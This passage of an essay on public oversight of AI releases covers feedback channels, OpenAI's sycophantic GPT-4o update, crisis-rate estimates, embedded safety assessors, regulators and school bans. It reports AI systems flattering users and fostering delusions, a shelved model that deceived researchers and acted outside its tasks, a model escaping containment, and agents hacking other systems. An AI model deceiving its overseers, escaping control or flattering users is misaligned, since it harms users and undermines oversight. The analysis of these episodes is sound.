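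His point about legitimacy is less convincing when the effects of a release spread far beyond its users, since Dewey bases a public's claim on those effects. Whether participation is redundant depends on how well the existing institutions work. The EU has an AI law and officials to enforce it. In the United States, Austin describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to set up a standards body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Unlike the stockbrokers' body, it would not answer to a federal regulator.

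Himmelreich wants to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic, not to leave experts alone. This fits a reasonable test of framing, which allows people to act through representatives they can replace, and it weakens the case for company-run surveys more than the case for public control. An agency could hold hearings before setting the conditions for a release, publish its reasons and answer to a legislature that can overrule it.

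Ovadya and colleagues argue against leaving everything to governments. They say that companies can act faster and know more about their own systems, that some governments are undemocratic, and that AI crosses borders. Those are good reasons for companies to hold public panels while legislatures catch up. But a company that sets up a panel voluntarily can narrow the panel's remit, ignore its advice or close it down, and only an outside authority can stop the company from doing so.

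## Who observes the results

After a release, a developer can see millions of conversations with its model, but not what happens after people close the app. A head teacher can see some of that, such as how homework has changed, but only in one school. The people affected can judge a release only if somebody combines such observations and somebody other than the developer can check them.

### Where the evidence goes

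| Channel | What it can show | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether a user liked an answer | The developer |
| A/B tests | Which of two versions users prefer and come back to | The developer |
| Usage logs | What people type, how often and for how long | The developer, within privacy law |
| Incident reports | Events that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting | The developer, for complaints sent to it; outside groups, for public databases |
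| Outside studies | Answers to whatever question the researchers chose | The researchers, though the developer can change the model or close their accounts |
| Journalism | Individual cases, and what insiders are willing to tell | News organisations |
| Lawsuits | Private chats and internal documents in a single dispute | The parties and the court |

Users produce the ratings, test results and logs, but they don't see the combined data. A user who gets a worrying answer can't tell whether such answers are rare or common.

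Outsiders have more freedom but much less information. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that public AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about any AI system. They can show roughly how often each type of event makes the news, but not how a particular model behaves.

Researchers who test a chatbot themselves have a different problem, because the model can change after the test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns each on two OpenAI models, and two graders scored the answers. It also tested the same model through the same programming interface two months apart and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. An audit can therefore be out of date by the time anyone reads it, and readers may not know unless the developer announces its updates.

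### Feedback for engineers and feedback for citizens

Developers have also invited the public to red-team their systems, which means trying to make them misbehave in order to find their weak points. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people red-teamed models from the leading developers at the DEF CON hackers' conference in Las Vegas, in an event the White House had announced. Other organisers tried different formats. The online contest Adversarial Nibbler collected prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. At a workshop in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, residents spent part of the time attacking a model and part of it working out how they might use one.

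Researchers who observed the DEF CON event interviewed 28 people who do, teach or organise red-teaming, and heard two views of what red-teaming is for. Instrumental feedback helps improve the product, while deliberative feedback helps people oversee it by getting them to discuss how the technology affects their lives and who should be accountable for it. If a visitor gets a chatbot to give the wrong closing time for polling stations, an engineer can use the mistake instrumentally by adding the question to a test set. The same mistake can lead to deliberative feedback if election officials and voters discuss whether a chatbot should answer questions about voting at all.

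The Tulsa workshop leaned towards deliberation, the online contest leaned towards product improvement, and DEF CON fell in between. Both kinds of feedback are useful, but developers have much more reason to pay for the kind that improves their products. One student who took part in a public event worried that the companies were gathering valuable data while looking generous. An industry specialist thought thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were a decent way to collect information, but noted that nobody outside the companies could tell how that information affected retraining.

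One organiser doubted that the public wants to be involved in the details of AI design, and thought people mainly want protection. That is close to Lippmann's view, and it may be true of most people most of the time, but they still need someone to check whether they are protected. In the United States, people who test AI models in good faith outside an official event have no specific legal protection, and a company can suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms.

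### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The episode is the best-documented case of a developer learning from a mistake in public release, and it also shows that ratings can be badly misleading.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. OpenAI believes that each change looked good on its own, but that together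 they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If user approval counts for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. If approval counts for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the honest one 0.64. Nobody has decided that the model should flatter people, and each signal still measures the same thing.

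OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

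The doubts came from people whose job was to talk to the model and judge its manner, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that some of these testers found the model slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible, since a discussion on Slack is not a formal warning. But they give different impressions of how much the company knew, and outsiders know about the channel only because employees talked to reporters.

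OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and a few experts' unease, and it relied on the metrics. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is sympathetic, arguing that the checks added up to something like hundreds of signals, that strange models are common during development, and that relying on someone's feeling that a model is odd seems risky. That is a fair defence of the people who made the decision, but a weaker one of the process, which had quantified users' approval but not the experts' judgment.

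The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. When one asked, as a joke, about a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Others reported that it had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and had endorsed conspiracy theories. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

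OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce small updates as well as large and to list their known limitations. OpenAI had admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback, and had said it would give more to users' long-term satisfaction.

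The company learned something real from the release, which supports the safety-learning claim. The release exposed a fault that hundreds of checks had missed, and the company repaired it within days and explained what happened in unusual detail. It is less clear how much the company needed a worldwide release to learn this. Its own experts had noticed something and a competitor already had a test for the fault, so a slower launch to a few thousand volunteers, with the experts able to block a wider release, might have been enough.

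Users exposed ChatGPT's flattery by talking to one another. In the A/B test, people reacted separately to the answers they were given, and a compliment seen on its own is pleasant. When users compared answers on social media, they saw that ChatGPT was calling everyone a genius and realized it was flattering them. Dewey thought that a public finds out what is wrong through this kind of communication, which a count of private reactions can't replace.

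But the correction was less complete than it looked. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had written that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The most obvious flattery was gone, and the complaints died down.

User approval did not become a better guide afterwards. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and better at pushing back against delusions, and some users said they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o the following February, its fans protested. Fortune (2026) put its remaining daily users at about 100,000. Because OpenAI's users had wanted the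 flattery both removed and restored, their preferences do not settle what a model should do.

### 1.2 million people a week

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

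The post gave percentages, not numbers of people. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so others could do the multiplication, as the Australian Psychological Society did on its website:

- suicidal planning or intent: 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week
- psychosis or mania: 0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The weekly figure also can't be converted to a yearly one, because it is unclear how many of the same people return each week.

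Rare events are hard to count, as OpenAI acknowledged. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 per cent, or 800,000 people, and the software detects 80 per cent of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 other users, it will flag about 1.04 million people in total, and more than a third of those will be false alarms. If it wrongly flags 10 in every 10,000, the total rises to about 1.44 million. This small change in the error rate adds about 400,000 people to the estimate, and OpenAI did not publish the error rates readers would need to correct for this.

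The figure establishes the size of the company's responsibility, because the company was shaping how ChatGPT responded to more than a million people a week on a matter of life and death. It does not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and some of them will tell a chatbot. ChatGPT may even help some of them by persuading them to call a crisis line. To find out whether it helps or harms people, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and don't use it.

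OpenAI reported large improvements at the same time. More than 170 clinicians had helped it write and grade answers. In 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On a separate automated test, 91 per cent of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77 per cent for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 9 per cent can't be applied to the 1.2 million people. Clinicians grading the same answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of judgment.

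Before OpenAI published the rate, hardly anyone else could have known it, because only the company had the conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025 its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI could have measured the rate earlier, but nobody outside the company could force it to.

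Other people did know there was a problem. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested its technology around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She later said that some harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". People were writing on Reddit about using ChatGPT for therapy and company. Dai and colleagues say that such posts increased after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, and that researchers could have spotted the increase almost as it happened. Families knew about individual cases, often too late. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the company's automated systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

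The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI estimates that more than 11,000 times as many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. The Times counted confirmed crises and OpenAI's estimate covers possible signs, but the gap still illustrates the limits of journalism. Reporters can establish that a harm exists and make a company answer questions about it, but they can't tell whether it affects one user in a thousand or one in a million.

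### People who never see the buttons

Ratings come from people who took part in the conversation. A public in Dewey's sense includes those whom other people's dealings affect indirectly. For ChatGPT, these include teachers, families and workers who lose business to it, and they have no way to rate the conversations that affect them.

A student asks an AI model for an essay, gets a good one, and gives it a thumbs-up. The data records the student's satisfaction but not the problem for the teacher, who has to work out who wrote the essay. If the company trains the model on that rating, the model will produce more of what the student wanted, which will raise its approval score and make the teacher's problem worse.

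Another reason A/B tests miss such effects is that the effects can reach both groups. If half the pupils in a class have the new version and half the old, the teacher changes the homework for the whole class. Comparing the two groups then doesn't reveal the change, even in a perfectly run test with a million users.

There are good objections to drawing such a sharp line. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, including many teachers, parents and translators who know about its effects at work and at home. But the product collects their feedback only on individual answers. A translator who loses a client to ChatGPT may still give one of its translations a thumbs-up for being good.

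Users, not bystanders, caught the sycophantic update. When a fault annoys users, the developer has the information and the incentive to fix it, and bystanders add little. Bystanders matter most when the user is content but someone else is harmed, or when the user is in no state to judge. For example, someone losing touch with reality may rate the chatbot very highly while their partner is alarmed.

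Job displacement is even harder to observe. An illustrator with fewer commissions can't know whether clients turned to AI, hired someone cheaper or ran out of money, so a feedback button or complaint form can't establish the cause. That takes wage records, employers' hiring data and economists with time to study them. The developer has no special advantage in this work, but it can contribute its records of which tasks people give the model. Economists could compare these with what happens to jobs that involve those tasks.

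### Reports from the people affected

Dai and colleagues propose one way to gather the missing observations, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People who think a particular AI system has harmed them report it. Whoever runs the scheme decides in advance what kind of pattern will lead to action, then combines the reports over time to see whether they form a pattern.

Dai and colleagues take as their model the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One report of chest pain after an injection proves little, but an unusual number for one vaccine prompts an investigation. With the Covid vaccines, doctors first noticed scattered cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Analysis of the reports later helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection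 Bureau, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a response. Customers get replies, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that has resulted from patterns in the complaints.

They also compare the sycophantic update with cases of "spiritual delusion" described on Reddit at about the same time, in which ChatGPT had spent weeks persuading someone that they had a cosmic mission. The flattery was funny and easy to show in a screenshot, so it spread on X and OpenAI acted within days. The delusions developed slowly, in long private conversations, and produced no comparable response at the time. Dai and colleagues accept that the delusions were also much harder to fix than the flattery, which OpenAI could remove by restoring an old version. Still, a company that relies on viral posts to find faults will find the amusing ones first.

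The proposal allows reports from people other than users, such as friends and relatives, or patients whose doctors use an AI system. In one sample report, someone writes that the model has been calling their partner a "chosen one". But in the scheme sketched for ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the scheme and users do the reporting. That would be the quickest to set up, because OpenAI knows when it changed the model and can change it back, but it would also leave the company free to narrow the questions or withhold the answers. A government agency or charity would be more independent but would have less information, and outside schemes often close when their funding ends.

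Reports also have a statistical weakness, because not everyone who is harmed files one. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people in one group and 300 in another, and 10 per cent of the first group's victims report it, compared with 40 per cent of the second's. The scheme receives 100 reports from the first group and 120 from the second, so the less affected group looks worse off. People may also flood a scheme with complaints to punish a company they dislike. Reports are therefore better for detecting a problem than for measuring it, and the people running the scheme need the developer's usage data to measure it.

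### What the law makes companies disclose

Some laws already require developers to report incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makers of the most powerful models must notify the state's emergency office of a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days, and members of the public can also file reports. But the law concerns catastrophes, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury, or harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people at once. Distressing conversations do not fit the definition, even if a million people have them separately at home. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering such harm, since its serious incidents include a death, or serious harm to a person's health, to which an AI system led directly or indirectly. Someone still has to link the harm to the system, and that link is often disputed in individual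 cases.

The October figures gave a rate, and a law will produce one only if it requires companies to report it. Another California law, SB 243, requires something closer to this. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish data from the reports. Companies may argue about whether a general assistant counts as a companion. The number of referrals can also fall because fewer users are in distress or because the software has become worse at detecting distress.

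Access to data would let outsiders check such numbers. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Lawmakers wrote it with social networks in mind, so it covers a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot counts as one of these platforms or search engines.

Chat logs are more private than most social media posts, and few people would want a university reading what they told ChatGPT. Researchers could avoid reading them by running their own detection software on the company's servers and taking away only the totals. They could check the software's error rates on conversations that users had agreed to share. An agency could then compare the company's figure of 0.15 per cent with the researchers' own.

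### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI has instead given some outsiders inside access. Before the autumn of 2026, outside testers mostly worked with whatever a company sent them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

On 12 September, after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas and seven principles for such work, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire,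 which all study how AI models behave or what goes on inside them.

The terms are more generous than before but more restrictive than Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the publication rules in his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

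Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states the pilot's conditions. Transluce's staff get six weeks, take no payment and need OpenAI's approval. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They will examine at least one model that only employees use, but can't publish results about it. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access and can't replace other kinds of public oversight.

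In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's Slack. The sycophancy episode suggests that the lack of Slack access is a serious gap, since according to the employees the warnings about HH were there. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

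These organisations are capable and credible, and their right to publish what OpenAI withheld from them is valuable. Outside evaluators have already changed public debate. In November, a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. However, the OpenAI assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". They may show the public whether a model deceives its makers, but nobody has asked the assessors to study its effects on pupils, marriages or wages.

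### Trials of AI tutors

The best evidence about a product's effects on society comes from trials that compare people who get it with similar people who don't. Schools are a good place for these trials because a class can start using an AI tutor on a known date and pupils already take tests. But schools may not learn much about AI tutors in general from a single trial.

In one hypothetical randomised trial of a tutor, pupils use it for practice in teacher-led lessons, and their test scores rise by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. In a second hypothetical randomised trial of the same tutor, students use it alone whenever they like, and their grades fall by 0.35 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

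Both results could be correct because the students used the tutor in different ways, so averaging them would be a mistake. If real trials came out like this, it would be hard to believe any general claim that AI tutors help or harm. Test scores also measure learning in a way that ratings can't, because a student may find every answer from a tutor clear and helpful and still learn less than by struggling with the problem alone.

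Developers also study their own products. That doesn't justify dismissing their results, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work. OpenAI has studied ChatGPT's study mode, which is meant to guide students instead of giving them the answer. In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), it describes promising gains and asks how to measure a learner's progress over time, not only in a final exam. The question is sensible, and teachers and parents could have helped choose it before the product reached students.

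An eight-week trial can take most of a year to plan, run and write up, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers also find only what they decide to measure, and scores and grades are the obvious choice. A teachers' union or a parents' association would probably ask them to measure marking hours and screen time too, which would take little extra effort.

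## Who can revise or stop a deployment

A teachers' union that had measured marking hours would still need a way to act on the result. It could write to OpenAI, persuade schools to drop ChatGPT, complain to a regulator, go to court or campaign for a law, and a different body would make the decision in each case.

Since 2022, AI deployments have changed or stopped in four main ways. Developers have altered or withdrawn their own models. Customers have complained or threatened to leave. Courts and regulators have applied the law. Organised members of the public have acted through their own institutions, such as school districts. These categories overlap, because a regulator also works for the public and a school district is also a customer. The useful question in each case is whose decision stands when the others disagree.

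### Developers

Developers can act fastest because they usually see a model's faults first and control the computers it runs on. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. In autumn 2026, it stopped a model before its public release.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to be much better at working without human help, in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the new model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes this as a decision about safety. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. In November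 the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a flagship model, which costs money while rivals keep releasing theirs. But the episode is better evidence for testing than for iterative deployment. OpenAI found these faults before any customer had used the model, although it probably developed some of its tests from earlier releases.

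OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models when it made that announcement. A research model had got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. In November, OpenAI said it can now cut off the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. No court or parliament could act nearly that fast, and speed matters more than almost anything else if a model is loose on the internet.

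The pause in August shows more clearly how much the company decides for itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two concerns: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own risk rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the following month. The company had written the threshold, judged how close the model came to it, and decided when the safeguards were good enough to go ahead.

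Scientists who commented on OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 welcomed it but wanted outside checks on such decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process", and that outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI had made this one. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause of the failure, which is a reasonable worry about any replacement released within two months. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought talk of slowing down was beside the point and asked for enforceable rules "led by governments and not by AI companies".

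Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people were debating the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is good, but carmakers also know that a regulator can order a recall. No American authority had clear legal power to make OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1. If a competitor had released a stronger model in early October, OpenAI could have reversed the decision without anyone's permission.

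### Customers

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Some ChatGPT users had built their work around it, and some had come to treat it as a friend. They complained when Altman answered questions on Reddit the next day, and he promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. It was back in their menu within a week. Altman conceded that withdrawing models so suddenly had been a mistake, and said users would get plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o permanently.

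Free users did not get GPT-4o back. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Users protested, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps to explain the difference. It argues that members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and that managers listen more to complaints from people who might leave. In August 2025, many subscribers, each paying about $20 a month, were angry at the same time and could cancel immediately. By February, most had moved to newer models, and too few enthusiasts remained to worry a company of OpenAI's size.

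Customers therefore have influence, but how much depends on their value to the company, and they use it for their own interests. Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth complained and got it back within days. Adam Raine's parents, who believed that this warmth had helped to kill their son, had to hire lawyers. They sued over his conversations with GPT-4o on 26 August 2025, about two weeks after the model's return.

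Unlike an individual subscriber, a large business can write a notice period into its contract. This protects the business but not its employees, if they are the ones the model affects. Neither kind of customer has any say over which models OpenAI builds next.

### Regulators and Grok

In late December 2025, X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's xAI, added a feature for editing pictures on the site with xAI's chatbot, Grok. People used it to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

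What followed was quick by the standards of government:

- On 9 January 2026 X limited image editing through Grok's account on the site to paying subscribers, which mostly annoyed people further.
- On 10 and 11 January Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.
- On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows it to fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.
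- On 14 January California's attorney general announced an inquiry, and X said it would stop Grok's account from putting real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too.

The wider restriction came about three weeks after the new feature. Malaysia lifted its block later in January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised safeguards. The fix was incomplete, and Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce such images in early February.

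X decided on the technical change, while each government decided whether people in its country could use Grok. Most of the victims had never asked Grok for anything, so they are a clear example of a public in Dewey's sense. Neither ratings nor cancelled subscriptions would have helped them much. They got a result through the press and governments that were prepared to act.

Regulators also had the advantage that many countries already had laws against this, so Ofcom did not need to work out whether the British public wanted software that undresses strangers in images. No such law covers most effects of AI on schools or jobs, and a regulator who wanted to step in would first have to find a legal basis.

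At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made the service unavailable there. The authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. So a regulator can stop a chatbot's deployment across a whole country and attach conditions to its return. But these conditions covered only privacy and age, because of the limits of data protection law, and did not address other complaints, such as a teacher's about homework.

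### The states go to court

Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted with suicide or violence. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

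These suits came almost four years after ChatGPT's launch and have not yet produced a judgment. A judge or jury will decide them unless the two sides settle. A court cannot reverse a death, though it could later relax or tighten an order about how ChatGPT treats children.

Lawsuits by states can nevertheless achieve a great deal. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994, and other states followed. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and open internal documents to the public. Voters in most states elect their attorney general, so the lawsuits were also a fairly direct way for the public to act. But the settlement came four and a half years after the first lawsuit, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

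### What Brussels can order

The European Commission has the strongest formal power in any of these cases. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. It can also challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which make the final decision.

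These powers are still largely untested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Withdrawal would work much better for a hosted service than for a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

Ordinary people have only indirect ways to revise or stop a deployment. Anyone can tell a national authority that a company has broken the EU AI Act, but only companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a specific right to complain about it to the Commission's AI Office. A parents' association would have to persuade an official or a member of the European Parliament to take an interest.

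### Washington's informal veto

The US federal government has influenced releases without a clear legal power to stop them. A June 2026 presidential order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

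A month later, CNBC's sources said the administration was now dictating which companies could have the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. It had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not give approvals for private companies' releases. Both statements appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), and both may be true, since a request from the White House can be hard to refuse even if it has no legal force.

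The democratic case for this arrangement is that voters elected the president, not Altman, and that a phone call can delay a release much sooner than a statute can. But people need to know what the government is asking for. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that by 10 September the White House had not published the testing framework it finalised in August. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had got officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to one of its own offices.

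Even by Lippmann's modest standard, the public should be able to tell whether those in charge are following a settled rule. But if the White House delays a model, voters cannot know whether it found a danger, did a favour for a competitor or wanted something else from the company.

The government's agreement with the developers has since become more specific. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the agreement is not binding. An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it, but the agreement does not oblige the company to stop the deployment.

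Congress has three serious proposals that would create a legal power to block a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who could block a model | How |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revised version) | The federal government, through a new regulator in the Commerce Department | It could block dangerous models, relying on independent organisations to check them |
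| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The same kind of regulator | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary could block a release after tests by government evaluators, and could issue emergency orders to halt a model |

The MONITOR Act differs from the other two bills in what happens if officials do nothing. Its licensing system keeps a model unreleased until somebody approves it, while under the other two the model would presumably be released unless somebody objected. Inaction by an official who is short of staff or reluctant to upset a large company would therefore have opposite effects.

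Congress had not passed any of them by early December. The Secretary's emergency powers under the SAFE AI Act would begin almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, quotes the sponsors describing the draft as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three would override stronger state laws. In July, by contrast, the original FRONTIER Act aimed at uniform national standards, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress leaves stronger state laws in force, a state legislature could also give its own officials the power to block a model.

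### Two school districts

In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

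The districts have final authority over what pupils do in their classrooms, so they could act without OpenAI's agreement, a court ruling or a federal law. They can also reverse their decisions easily, as New York did in 2023 when it lifted its first block on ChatGPT after a few months. By the second attempt, officials had more than three further years of experience to draw on.

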